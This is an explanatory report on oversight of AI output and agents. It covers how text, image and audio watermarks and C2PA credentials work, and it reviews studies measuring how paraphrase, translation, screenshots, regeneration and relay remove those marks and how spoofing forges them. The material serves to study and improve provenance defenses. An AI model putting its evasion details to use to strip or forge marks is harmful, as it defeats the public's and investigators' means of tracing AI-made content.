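# Marked outputs or tracked systems: what oversight of AI should attach to

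## What is the difference between overseeing an output and overseeing the system that made it?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers how people outside an AI system find out what it has done and decide who should answer for it. They can mark the system's outputs, such as text, images and code, and look for the marks later, or they can identify the system while it runs and record what it does.

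Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. By that date, about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary code on how to do this, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Over the same period, AI systems have begun to act as well as produce content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in concern from harmful output to harmful action, because a model with access to tools can open files, retrieve passwords, run code or move money, possibly before any person has checked. Some of these actions leave nothing that could be marked.

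Four terms help distinguish the two approaches. An *artifact* is anything an AI system produces that can exist apart from it, such as a text, image, file or piece of code. The *actor* is the system that acts, together with the run, account and operator behind it. A *mark* is any sign of origin that someone puts in, on or beside an artifact. A *laundering step* is a change that weakens or removes an artifact's mark, intentionally or not, while keeping the artifact useful.

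Suppose an agent (a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions) drafts a notice telling a town's residents to boil their tap water. A second model, from another company, rewrites it in plainer language. A tool lays the words out as an image, and a social media account posts it. These steps are all ordinary. A resident who sees the post has only the image to judge by.

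### Four kinds of mark

A *visible label* is a sign that people can see or hear without special tools, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture.

A *content credential* is a signed statement of origin attached to a file under C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) explains that if anyone alters the statement, the signature is no longer valid.

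A *watermark* is embedded in the content, in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, and finding it requires a key or a detector. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, treats this embedding as the defining difference between a watermark and a credential, which travels alongside the content in a separate channel.

A *fingerprint* is a compact description of an artifact, which a company stores so it can match copies later. Fingerprinting doesn't change the artifact, so there is no mark to remove, but only people with access to the stored fingerprints can check for a match. For text, a provider can keep a verbatim log of what its model wrote.

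Policy documents group most of this under "provenance", meaning information about where content came from and how it has changed. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found that these documents use the term very consistently, unlike "watermark".

Storing fingerprints and logs comes close to overseeing the actor, but the voluntary code stops just short of that. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lets signatories fingerprint or log as a supplement to marking, but it limits the stored material to output data and states that nothing in the measure creates a general commitment to log prompts or user interactions. A company could follow the code fully and have a copy of the boil-water notice but no record of who asked for it.

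### The layers inside "actor"

"The AI did it" can refer to at least six things. The *model* is the trained system, which thousands of customers may be using at once. The *provider* is the company that hosts the model and holds the records of its use. The provider may not be the company that developed the model. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) illustrates this distinction with Microsoft, which builds products on OpenAI's models. The *agent* is the model plus the memory and tools that let it act. A *session* is one continuous conversation or agent run, recorded under one *account*. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets the agent running.

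The layers matter because each allows different remedies. A provider can withdraw a faulty model, end a session or close an account, while a court needs a person or a company to hold responsible. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for looking below the level of the model. They define an agent instance as one copy working for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory, and compare it to a numbered process on a computer. Two instances of one model can serve different users and behave differently, so they may deserve different treatment.

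*Attribution* means linking an observed artifact or action to the session, account or operator behind it. The link to the operator is often the weakest, since many online services identify users only by a pseudonym. Agents are not legal entities, so Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", in which someone verifies a legal identity and ties it to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. For instance, a trusted party could hold it and disclose it only for legal action.

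### Three questions a mark might answer

Someone who finds a mark on the notice may want to know whether AI was involved, which model was used, or which run or account produced the notice. The marks now in use are more helpful for some of these questions than for others.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company can use its watermark key to establish only how likely it is that Claude, its family of models, wrote part of a text. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, or rule out another company's model. Nor can a positive result separate writing from heavy editing, a distinction that United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes as the difference between "processed by" and "authored by". It gives the example of a person who asks Claude to restructure their own document. Claude generates the sentences afresh, so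 the result can carry the watermark even though every idea in it is the person's.

The European Commission's code encourages signatories to include the name of the AI system, the company and the time in a credential, and allows them to add the model's identifier and version. Those last two details would identify the model that made the file, for as long as the credential stays with it.

Anthropic puts no information identifying the run or the account in its watermark or its credentials. This choice is defensible on privacy grounds, but the technology does not require it. NIST lists unique identifiers among the things a watermark can hold, and Young and colleagues describe watermarks that contain a reference number for looking up a fuller record elsewhere. Such a number would let an investigator trace an artifact back to the actor, rather than start from the provider's records and hope to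 match them to the artifact.

Even a full set of answers would not show whether the water is safe to drink. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of disinformation law, notes that provenance tools verify a file's source and integrity, which is a more superficial check than verifying that a human made it unaided or that it is true.

A finished output also provides only limited evidence of how it was made. Human prose may resemble a model's, and people can revise a model's prose until it reads like their own, so style cannot settle how a text was written. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) concludes that where origin really matters, people should preserve drafts, notes, source records and authenticated workspaces as evidence while they work. This advice is for writers, but the same reasoning is the basic argument for keeping records of an agent as it acts.

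### Four laundering steps

*Paraphrase* puts the same content in different words. Editors and translators do it all day.

*Re-rendering* produces the same content again in another form: a screenshot, a re-saved photograph, a printed page that someone scans.

*Obfuscation* changes code so that it does the same job but is harder to read or recognise. Some people do this to hide where code came from. Web developers do something similar when they shorten names and delete comments to make pages load faster. Anthropic says comments are one of the few places in code where its watermark can work.

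*Relay* means passing an artifact through another tool or model, as the boil-water notice passes from the first model to the second. This can remove a mark or replace it. If Claude translates a text that another company's model wrote, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word of it.

The European Commission's code lists screenshots, recompression, paraphrasing, translation cycles and print-and-scan as "typical processing operations", and deals with deliberate removal and forgery separately. It requires less when someone feeds marked content into a signatory's system. Signatories promise best efforts to preserve existing metadata, such as a credential, but this promise does not cover another company's watermark.

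### What each kind of oversight could see

For the boil-water notice, the two approaches would have the following to work with.

| Step | Someone who has only the artifact | Someone who has the actor's records |
|---|---|---|
| An agent drafts the text | The first provider's watermark, if the text is long enough to hold one | At the first provider: the session, the account and the time, plus the instructions and tool calls if the provider keeps them |
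| A second model rewrites it | Little or nothing of the first watermark; perhaps a new one from the second provider | At the second provider: a different session, perhaps a different account, and some text of unknown origin |
| A tool turns it into an image | No watermark that a text detector can read until someone extracts the words; perhaps a credential that names the tool | On the machine that ran the tool: a log linking the text to the image, if anyone switched logging on |
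| An account posts the image | A visible label, if the poster added one; the credential, if the platform kept it; a match, if someone had stored a fingerprint | At the platform: the account and the time of upload, with possibly no sign that software did the posting |

The artifact column may be empty from the start because the code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 150 English words. Many public notices are shorter than that.

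The records column contains more information, but up to four organisations each hold a piece of it, and nobody can join the pieces unless an identifier travelled with the text. Joining them would reveal things that no mark could show, such as what the agent had read before it wrote the notice, or whether it also emailed the local hospital. Some records may be missing, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the operator runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there is no cloud account and no provider with an audit trail.

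### Marks worth keeping and marks worth losing

Suppose a water company signs all its notices with a content credential. The company wants the credential to stay on because it shows where the notice came from. If a messaging app strips it, the company can publish the signed file again. Now suppose a hoax notice carries an AI watermark. The watermark warns readers that the notice was made with AI, so the hoaxer has a reason to remove it.

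Susser and colleagues conclude that an AI watermark should be designed to be difficult to remove, whereas a traditional watermark, which vouches for something, should be difficult to forge. They call an AI watermark functionally the opposite of a digital signature, because it should survive a fair amount of alteration, while a signature should break when someone alters the document.

Young and colleagues recount that Microsoft's researchers first built the approach behind content credentials to certify authentic news and other media, and that the standard later grew to cover the disclosure of AI content. It is better suited to certifying authentic media. Adobe, which makes photo-editing software, lets creators add their names and social media accounts to a credential, and a photographer who does so has good reason to keep it attached, but someone passing off a generated picture as a photograph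 can remove the credential by taking a screenshot.

So a missing mark means different things in the two cases. If residents know that the water company signs everything, they have reason to doubt an unsigned notice. If a signature is lost by accident, the worst result is that people distrust a genuine notice until they check it. Readers can infer very little from a missing AI watermark, because the author may be human, someone may have paraphrased the text, or the provider may never have marked it. An updated text of *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) describes OpenAI's text watermark as limited to the EU or to customers who opt in. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists other innocent causes, including older models, short passages and unusual settings.

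Susser and colleagues say that whoever checks content would have to treat missing signed metadata as suspicious for its absence to matter. This works only if everyone attaches such records to everything, including human work. That requires a stable and fairly centralised media environment in which the parties are not trying to deceive each other, and hoaxers would be less of a worry there to begin with.

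Whether someone wants to keep or remove an AI mark depends on who holds the artifact. A publisher with a legal duty to disclose AI content wants to keep the same mark that a hoaxer wants to remove. Warning marks can also be forged. Young and colleagues examine "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. A forged AI mark on a genuine boil-water notice could persuade people to ignore the notice, so a good warning mark has to resist forgery as well as removal.

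### True and false positives

A detector can miss a mark or flag an item that has none. Its *true positive rate* is the share of marked items it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of unmarked items it flags.

If 100 of 1,000 notices came from a model with a watermark, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% would find 90 of them, and with a false positive rate of 1% it would wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so 90 of its 99 flags would be right. If only 10 of the notices had carried a watermark, the same detector would find 9 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A false positive rate that sounds tiny can therefore still be too high for a school or a court. According to Susser and colleagues, watermarks have an advantage over tools that guess from style because the detector looks for a deliberately planted pattern, and designers can often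 guarantee a limit on false positives.

Laundering mostly lowers the share of marked notices that the detector finds, rather than changing the share of unmarked notices it flags. If people paraphrase the original 100 marked notices and the detector then finds only 30, the other 70 pass as clean, and it still flags 9 unmarked notices. Neither rate measures coverage, which is the share of AI-written notices that are marked. If another 100 of the notices came from a model that does not mark its text, the detector would still find 90% of the marked notices when nobody had paraphrased them, but fewer than half of all the notices that AI wrote.

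Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much AI content is circulating than to judge single items, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individuals. This works when the true and false positive rates are known. The marked share of all notices is then the flagged share minus the false positive rate, divided by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the 99 flags, that gives (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 10%, which is correct even though nobody can tell which 9 flags were mistaken. After the paraphrasing there are only 39 flags, and an analyst who still assumes a 90% true positive rate would wrongly put the share at about 3%.

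## Does a watermark in text survive rewriting?

A watermark in text usually survives light editing but not a thorough rewrite. The evidence on edits between those extremes is mixed, and researchers testing the same watermark have detected it in anywhere from about 90% of paraphrased texts to none. The way the watermark is embedded in the words explains much of this disagreement.

### The green list

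A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed tilting the draw:

1. A random number generator takes a secret key and the token just written as its starting point, or seed.
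2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list", which holds a fixed share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
3. The software adds a bonus δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the altered probabilities, and that token seeds the next split.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists for any text, without running the model, and count the green tokens. A writer who has never seen the lists will hit green about γ of the time. The detector measures how far the green count g, in a text of T tokens, exceeds that expectation, in standard deviations:

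z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text passes by luck about 3 times in 100,000.

The share of green tokens depends on how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the bonus multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If green tokens start with half of the probability, their share rises to 88%. If a single red token starts with 99%, the green share rises only from 1% to 7%, so the model still nearly always writes that token and the position adds almost nothing to the watermark. A stricter version bans red tokens outright, which makes any marked text of 16 tokens or more detectable but sometimes bans the only correct word.

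In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, about 100 tokens would be green by chance. If the bonus raises the count to 140, z = 40/√50, or about 5.7, which is well above the threshold.

If someone paraphrases the text and only a quarter of the positions that carried the signal remain intact, the surplus of 40 green tokens shrinks to 10, g falls to about 110 and z to about 1.4. Roughly 8% of unmarked texts score that high, so the result is useless as evidence. But with 55% of tokens green, z still grows with the square root of the length. It reaches 4 at about 1,600 tokens, or some 1,200 English words, which is sixteen times the 100 tokens needed before paraphrasing. The watermark may therefore still be detectable in a paraphrased dissertation, but not in a paraphrased public notice.

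A rewrite that keeps about half the words can remove three quarters of the watermark's signal. The token before each position determines which list applies there, so a position keeps its signal only if both tokens survive. If a rewriter keeps each token with a probability of one half, independently of the others, only a quarter of neighbouring pairs stay intact. Real paraphrasers tend to keep whole phrases, so more pairs survive.

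A variant called Unigram avoids this problem by using one fixed green list, so changing a word weakens the watermark only at that word's position. But Unigram is also easier to forge, because its list doesn't depend on the preceding text. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* that a forger can infer green lists by querying a model, and that this gets harder as the lists depend on more of the preceding text.

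### SynthID-Text and Claude's watermark

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which also seeds its randomness with a key and the preceding text but draws the token differently.

SynthID-Text runs a knockout tournament instead of adding a bonus. In the simplest version, the model draws two candidate tokens from its ordinary probabilities. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for that round, and a candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0. A coin toss settles ties. Winners go on to further rounds, each with fresh zeros and ones. Feng and colleagues used 30 rounds when they tested SynthID.

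Thirty rounds would need about a billion candidates per token, but a formula gives the same result without drawing them. In each round, a token's probability p becomes p × (1 + b − q), where b is the 0 or 1 assigned to the token and q is the total probability of the tokens assigned a 1.

A model finishing the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" might give "overcast" a probability of 50%, "grey" 30% and "windy" 20%. If the round assigns a 1 to "grey" and "windy", q is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. "Overcast" then falls to 25%, while "grey" rises to 45% and "windy" to 30%. A different seed assigns the ones differently, so "overcast" may gain instead. Averaged over all seeds, every token keeps its original probability, which the green-list bonus does not guarantee. The detector regenerates the zeros and ones and checks whether the text contains more ones than the half expected by chance.

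The formula also shows why some text cannot carry a watermark. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, then q equals b, so the multiplier is 1 and the tournament has no effect.

Claude's watermark, which Anthropic explained in August 2026, is a version of SynthID-Text. In the company's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached the word "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark cannot influence the choice of word. Factual passages contain many such points, and short passages offer few choices overall. Similarly, if Claude corrects only a text's grammar and punctuation, the watermark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected.

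Watermark coverage has grown quickly. Anthropic's current list of supported models runs from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The company marks their output worldwide, both in its own products and when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the default settings that control word choice.

The watermark does not identify a user or chat, and Anthropic says the key would not reveal one either, so a positive result identifies only a family of models. Few people can run the test, because the detector is in private preview. It is open to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational bodies and European civil society groups, plus some companies that must check their own output. A resident who doubts a boil-water notice would have to ask one of them to check it.

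Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but that replacing every word will. Most rewriting falls between the two. Neither of the company's explanations gives a true or false positive rate for unedited or paraphrased text, so the best evidence on how well such a mark survives rewriting comes from outside tests of similar watermarks.

### A test against courtroom standards

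In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) asked whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court. They tested the green-list method, Unigram and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. For each method they wrote 15 prompts and ran each one twice, which gave 30 marked texts.

Before rewriting, the detectors found the watermark in 9 of 30 green-list texts, 5 of 30 Unigram texts and 6 of 30 SynthID texts.

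A small language model then paraphrased each text up to 15 times. Tamim and Khan kept only rewrites that stayed close to the original in meaning, changed enough of the wording and did not differ too much in length. Where the detectors had found the watermark before paraphrasing, it disappeared in 100 of 100 runs for the green list, 41 of 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID.

Those numbers look decisive, but I-can't-miss totals of this kind need a look at what went into them.

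The 100 green-list runs are rewrites of nine texts, and the 41 Unigram runs are rewrites of five. More importantly, every text was only 50 tokens long, a quarter of the length at which the EU code starts to require a mark. If half of the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens to pass a threshold of 4. A text with the 70% green share of the earlier example would score 2.8, so the detector would miss it even before any rewriting. The texts that did pass had only a small margin above the threshold.

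The models were also small, with 1.5 billion parameters for two of the methods and 9 billion for SynthID, and Tamim and Khan say they cannot draw conclusions about Google's production system. They expect the same result with larger models, and they regard their paraphraser as gentle. They may be right on both points, but the study is much better evidence about very short texts than about watermarks in general.

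The SynthID detector also wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased texts that people had written, or 5.4%, including a standard typing-test sentence. It flagged a text once its score rose 0.03 above the midpoint of 0.5. A higher cut-off would have avoided some of these false positives, but 24 of the 30 watermarked texts already fell in the "uncertain" band around the midpoint.

US federal courts ask, among other things, whether a scientific method has a known error rate. Tamim and Khan conclude that none of the three methods has one, because the rates shift with the settings and with any rewriting. A checklist can easily hide this problem. On their own 60-point scorecard, Unigram scored 40 and was graded "conditionally forensic ready", although its detector had found the fewest marks and detected none of those after paraphrasing.

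### Why the survival rates disagree

In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test with WaterPark, an open platform they built to try many kinds of rewriting against many watermarks. By Tamim and Khan's account of the results, SynthID's detection rate fell from 0.998 on clean text to 0.498 after moderate paraphrasing and 0.232 after translation. One pass through ChatGPT brought every method's detection rate below 30%. Detection also varied widely with the model that generated the text. Under the same rewriting, the detector found 85.8% of green-list texts from one model and 33.4% from another.

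Some papers that propose new watermarks also compare them with SynthID. These include the paper by Feng and colleagues, *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) and *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026). All three set their detectors to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

| Test of SynthID | Kind of rewriting | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A paraphrasing model changes either the wording or the order | 100% | 85–91% |
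| Liang and colleagues | Moderate paraphrase | 99.8% | 49.8% |
| Huo and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary rewrite | 99–100% | 24–44% |
| Huo and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, rewrite in different wording | 99–100% | 10–25% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 rewrite | 45–100% | 0–3% |

The kind of rewriting explains some of this spread, but not all. Using the same paraphrasing model, DIPPER, Feng and colleagues still found SynthID in 85–91% of texts, while Li and colleagues found it in 0–6%. Feng and colleagues limited what DIPPER could change in each run, scored the first 300 tokens and tied each seed to a single preceding token, so that each change affected few positions. Those choices probably account for part of the gap. Researchers also seldom tune a competing method to perform at its best. A single survival rate for "SynthID" means very little without the text length, the settings and the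 rewriter.

Building the mark into the model itself does not avoid the problem. The green list and SynthID both act when the model draws a token, so a thief who copies the model can run it without them. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, trained a mark into mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many internal sub-networks, or "experts". Three secretly chosen experts learn to favour green tokens. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, finds where those experts would have been active and counts the green tokens at the positions that follow.

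Across eight models, this detector found an average of 92.5% of marked texts at 300 tokens, with a target false positive rate of 1%, but only about half at 100 tokens. When the researchers trained a different model on the marked model's output, the new model's texts still carried the mark about 80% of the time. Paraphrasing weakened the mark much more than this did. When another company's model paraphrased the original texts, detection fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek, two of the marked models.

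### Marking the meaning

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, so several groups have tried to mark the meaning. The model drafts many candidates for its next sentence, and a separate program turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A secret key divides the space of embeddings into green and red regions, and the model keeps a candidate whose embedding falls in a green region.

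SemStamp, an early scheme of this kind, used the previous sentence to determine which regions were green. It therefore had the green list's weakness at the level of sentences, because paraphrasers often split, merge and reorder them. In tests by Li and colleagues, rewriting the text with GPT-3.5 cut SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22%, at a 5% false positive rate.

Huo and colleagues removed the dependence on order. In their scheme, SAMark, whether a sentence counts as green depends only on its own meaning. The generator also gives priority to candidate sentences well inside a green region, so that a small shift in meaning won't push them out. After GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the texts, SAMark still detected up to 90.2% of book summaries and 73–77% of ordinary web texts, at a 1% false-positive rate. The best competing scheme reached 57.5% in the comparison that Huo and colleagues highlight.

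SAMark takes more computation, generating about 47 tokens for every token it outputs. It took 0.22 seconds per output token, compared with 0.04 for SynthID, even though SAMark ran on different software meant for fast generation. It also isn't guaranteed to preserve the text's natural distribution. With its safeguards against repetition switched off, 7.7% of sentences were duplicates, compared with 0.3% with them on.

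AliMark, the scheme of Li and colleagues, writes a secret string of bits into the text, eight per sentence. Each bit depends on which side of a secret dividing line the sentence's embedding falls. To allow for restructuring, the detector tries merging neighbouring sentences and splitting single ones, then looks for the version that lines up best with the secret string.

AliMark's best detection rate after a GPT-3.5 rewrite was 60.2% at 1% false positives and 66.6% at 5%. Its worst at 1% was 29.2%, with a different model and different texts. AliMark also drafts 64 candidates per sentence, which is still few. If the bits were random, a candidate would match all eight once in 256 tries, so 64 candidates would include a perfect match about 22% of the time. Otherwise the model uses the closest one. With 8 candidates instead of 64, the detection rate at 5% false positives fell from 66.6% to 29.6%.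 Li and colleagues used models with under 2 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to a large commercial system.

A method that needs fewer resources has so far failed to reach the same goal. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) nudged a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, such as greater formality, and then looked for traces of the nudge in the finished text. The detection score is how often a marked text outscores an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. At a comparable level of fluency on one model, the best nudge scored 0.65 after a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase and 0.59 after a paragraph-level one, compared with 0.81 and 0.65 for the ordinary green list. A random direction worked about as well as a meaningful one, which suggests that the detector responded to general disturbance in the text rather than to its meaning.

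Meaning-level marks are therefore the best current defense against paraphrase, for a provider willing to generate and discard dozens of drafts. Detection still fails on a sizeable share of rewritten texts, and Feng and colleagues cite a proof that no strong watermark can withstand unlimited rewriting.

### What a positive result proves

A positive result shows that Claude probably chose many of the words, even if a person was the author. Translation is the clearest case. If a water company's staff write a notice in English and ask Claude for a Spanish version, the mark is as strong as in a notice that Claude invented. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same concern for press offices, whose own releases could carry an AI signature after Claude had only cleaned up, translated or formatted them. But a hoax that Claude drafted may well test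 negative if the hoaxer has it paraphrased elsewhere.

Editing weakens a watermark, but the strength of the mark does not show how much the text was edited. A 1,600-token text with 880 green tokens, where chance would give 800, has a z-score of 4. A model may have written all of it and a person reworded it until a quarter of the signal was left, or a person may have written 1,200 tokens and a model added 400, of which 70% are green. A detector that scores the text passage by passage could often distinguish these two cases. It could not distinguish a text that a model translated in full from one that a model composed, because both are marked throughout.

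A surviving mark also does not show that the text is unchanged since the model wrote it. If someone changes "boil your water" to "do not boil your water" in a long marked notice, nearly all the signal remains. Feng and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing. They tested it by reversing the sentiment of marked texts or replacing a few tokens, and SynthID's score revealed the alteration in at most 13% of the altered texts. Marks that are more robust to editing are more vulnerable to this kind of spoofing.

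Their remedy, Cocktail, puts two signals into every token. The first depends only on one preceding token and survives most edits. The second depends on all the preceding text, so changing one word disrupts it from there on. Cocktail treats text with both signals as intact and text with only the first as altered. It caught 89.5–100% of altered texts while wrongly flagging 1% of intact ones, though it can miss a change in the last few words. For a translation, an "intact" result would show only that nobody had changed Claude's wording since.

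Finally, the text may come from another model. The 80% detection rate reported by te Lintelo and colleagues came from a model that had only learned from marked text. Tamim and Khan list such inherited traces, along with deliberate forgery, among the reasons a genuine detection can point to the wrong source.

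## What happens to marks on images, audio and video when files are copied, re-rendered or reposted?

Everyday copying often removes a content credential from an image, recording or video but usually leaves a hidden watermark in place. Many programs discard the credential when they make a copy, but the copy has to reproduce the pixels or sound containing the watermark.

### What a content credential contains

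Suppose the water company's design software exports the boil-water notice as an image and signs it. C2PA (2025), the coalition behind the standard, explains what goes into the credential:

1. The software writes statements about the image, called assertions. One of them must list the actions that the signer says took place, such as "created" or "edited".
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's bytes, and records it as a second required assertion. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
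3. It ties the assertions together in a "claim" and signs this with a secret key. A certificate links the key to whoever holds it, much as a certificate links a website to its owner.
4. It can add a timestamp from an independent service. Without one, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires.

If someone later edits the image in another program that supports the standard, that program writes a new credential. The new credential lists the earlier image as an "ingredient" and includes the result of checking the earlier credential, so the credentials form a chain. An ingredient can also be the prompt that someone gave to an image generator, so a credential can hold information that would otherwise exist only in the provider's records.

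When a resident opens the notice, the checking software recalculates the hash and compares it with the recorded one. It then verifies the signature and checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. If every check passes, the resident knows who signed the notice and that nobody has altered it since. The checks don't establish whether the signer's statements are true.

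### Screenshots, conversions and undeclared edits

A screenshot is a new file that a device makes from what is on the screen. It never had a credential, so the checking software finds nothing to check and reports no error. Converting the notice to another format in a program that doesn't support credentials usually has the same result, because the program copies the pixels and drops the data it doesn't recognise.

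If someone edits a file without declaring the change and leaves the old credential attached, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. This would happen if a forger changed "boil your water" to "do not boil your water" in a signed notice. But the forger can avoid the failed check by taking a screenshot of the altered notice, which then looks like any other unsigned image.

A failed check doesn't prove tampering. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that recompressing an image changes its bytes and breaks the match even when the picture looks the same. Social media platforms routinely recompress images to make smaller versions for phones.

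### How a watermark gets into pixels and sound

Google's image watermark works quite differently from SynthID-Text, although they share a name. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that Google trains together. The encoder adds a faint pattern to a finished image, and the decoder looks for it. During training, software crops, compresses, rotates or otherwise changes both marked and unmarked images before the decoder sees them. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that

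minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, τ (tau) is a randomly chosen change and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the second for detecting one where none exists. The condition limits d, the visible difference between the original and marked images, to a small amount ε (epsilon).

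The encoder therefore learns patterns that survive those changes. Deleting the metadata has no effect on them, because it leaves the pixels alone.

Redundancy also helps a mark survive damage. Nemecek and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that hides 256 bits in an image, in their experiments. They counted the mark as present if the decoder read at least 192 of those bits (75%) correctly, so damage could flip 64 bits without preventing detection. An unmarked image would match about 128 bits by chance. If each bit were an independent coin toss, 192 matches would be eight standard deviations above that.

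Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits don't behave like fair coins. Google instead compares an image's score with the scores of n images that it knows to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the image if p is small enough. With n comparison images, p cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), so holding false positives to 0.1% takes at least 999 comparison images.

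SynthID can also carry a message, or payload. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits, far more than enough to number every image in the world. Google uses the payload to tell models and customers apart. The decoder detects the mark and reads the payload separately, so it can still detect the mark when the payload is too damaged to read. In that case, an investigator learns that AI was involved but loses any link to the actor.

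SynthID embeds its signal in the frequencies of a sound recording. In a video, it marks the individual frames and the audio track separately. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a clip in which Google's tool finds a watermark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the frames.

Google leaves some images unmarked, including flat-coloured logos and pictures that are almost a single colour, because the marking pattern would be visible. A boil-water notice in black letters on a white background may come close to this category.

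### Survival rates

Google tested SynthID-O against 30 everyday changes, including compression, cropping, rotation, added noise and colour filters. It set the detectors to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. Rijo reports the results for the most damaging versions of these changes. Nemecek and colleagues tested Pixel Seal on 500 images for each of three changes.

| Change to the image | Watermark | Still detected |
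|---|---|---|
| All 30 everyday changes, worst case | SynthID-O | 99.72% |
| All 30 everyday changes, worst case | Next best method | 83.37% |
| Several changes combined, at maximum strength | SynthID-O | 98.06% |
| Several changes combined, at maximum strength | Strongest rival | 55.96% |
| JPEG compression | Pixel Seal | 100% |
| 10% crop, then resizing | Pixel Seal | 100% |
| Simulated screenshot | Pixel Seal | 100% |

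These rates are much higher than those for paraphrased text, because a cropped or compressed photograph still contains most of the original picture. Someone paraphrasing a notice can replace every word and keep its meaning.

The numbers for SynthID-O come from Google's tests, though, and cover only still images. The tests simulated a screenshot by shrinking each image to 75% of its size, compressing it and enlarging it again, which is milder than some real screenshots. Photographing a screen adds glare, tilt and the screen's pixel grid. A survey of detectors by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU (2026)) reports that SynthID's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. The survey also cites a Reuters analysis from July, in which Meta's public detector failed to identify some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that heavy cropping can destroy the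 signal, which may be true, but heavy cropping is common.

Regeneration, in which another AI model rebuilds the picture so that it looks the same but has new pixels, does more damage. Gowal and colleagues made SynthID robust to weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models, but they don't claim it would withstand a determined expert. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the winning system in a 2024 watermark removal contest used regeneration to strip several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high.

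Even without such attacks, detectors perform unevenly. In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 providers of AI generation tools. Seven appeared to have no public detector of their own. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

### Finding a lost credential again

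A watermark that holds a reference number can lead back to a lost credential. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that watermarks and credentials are most useful when combined in this way.

Before the water company publishes its notice, the software hides an identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the credential in an online repository. If a resident later finds a screenshot of the notice, a checking tool reads the identifier and uses it to retrieve the credential from the repository. C2PA calls a credential that can be recovered this way a durable content credential.

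If the tool can't find a watermark, it can search the repository by fingerprint. C2PA recommends that a person review the matches, since similar pictures can have similar fingerprints.

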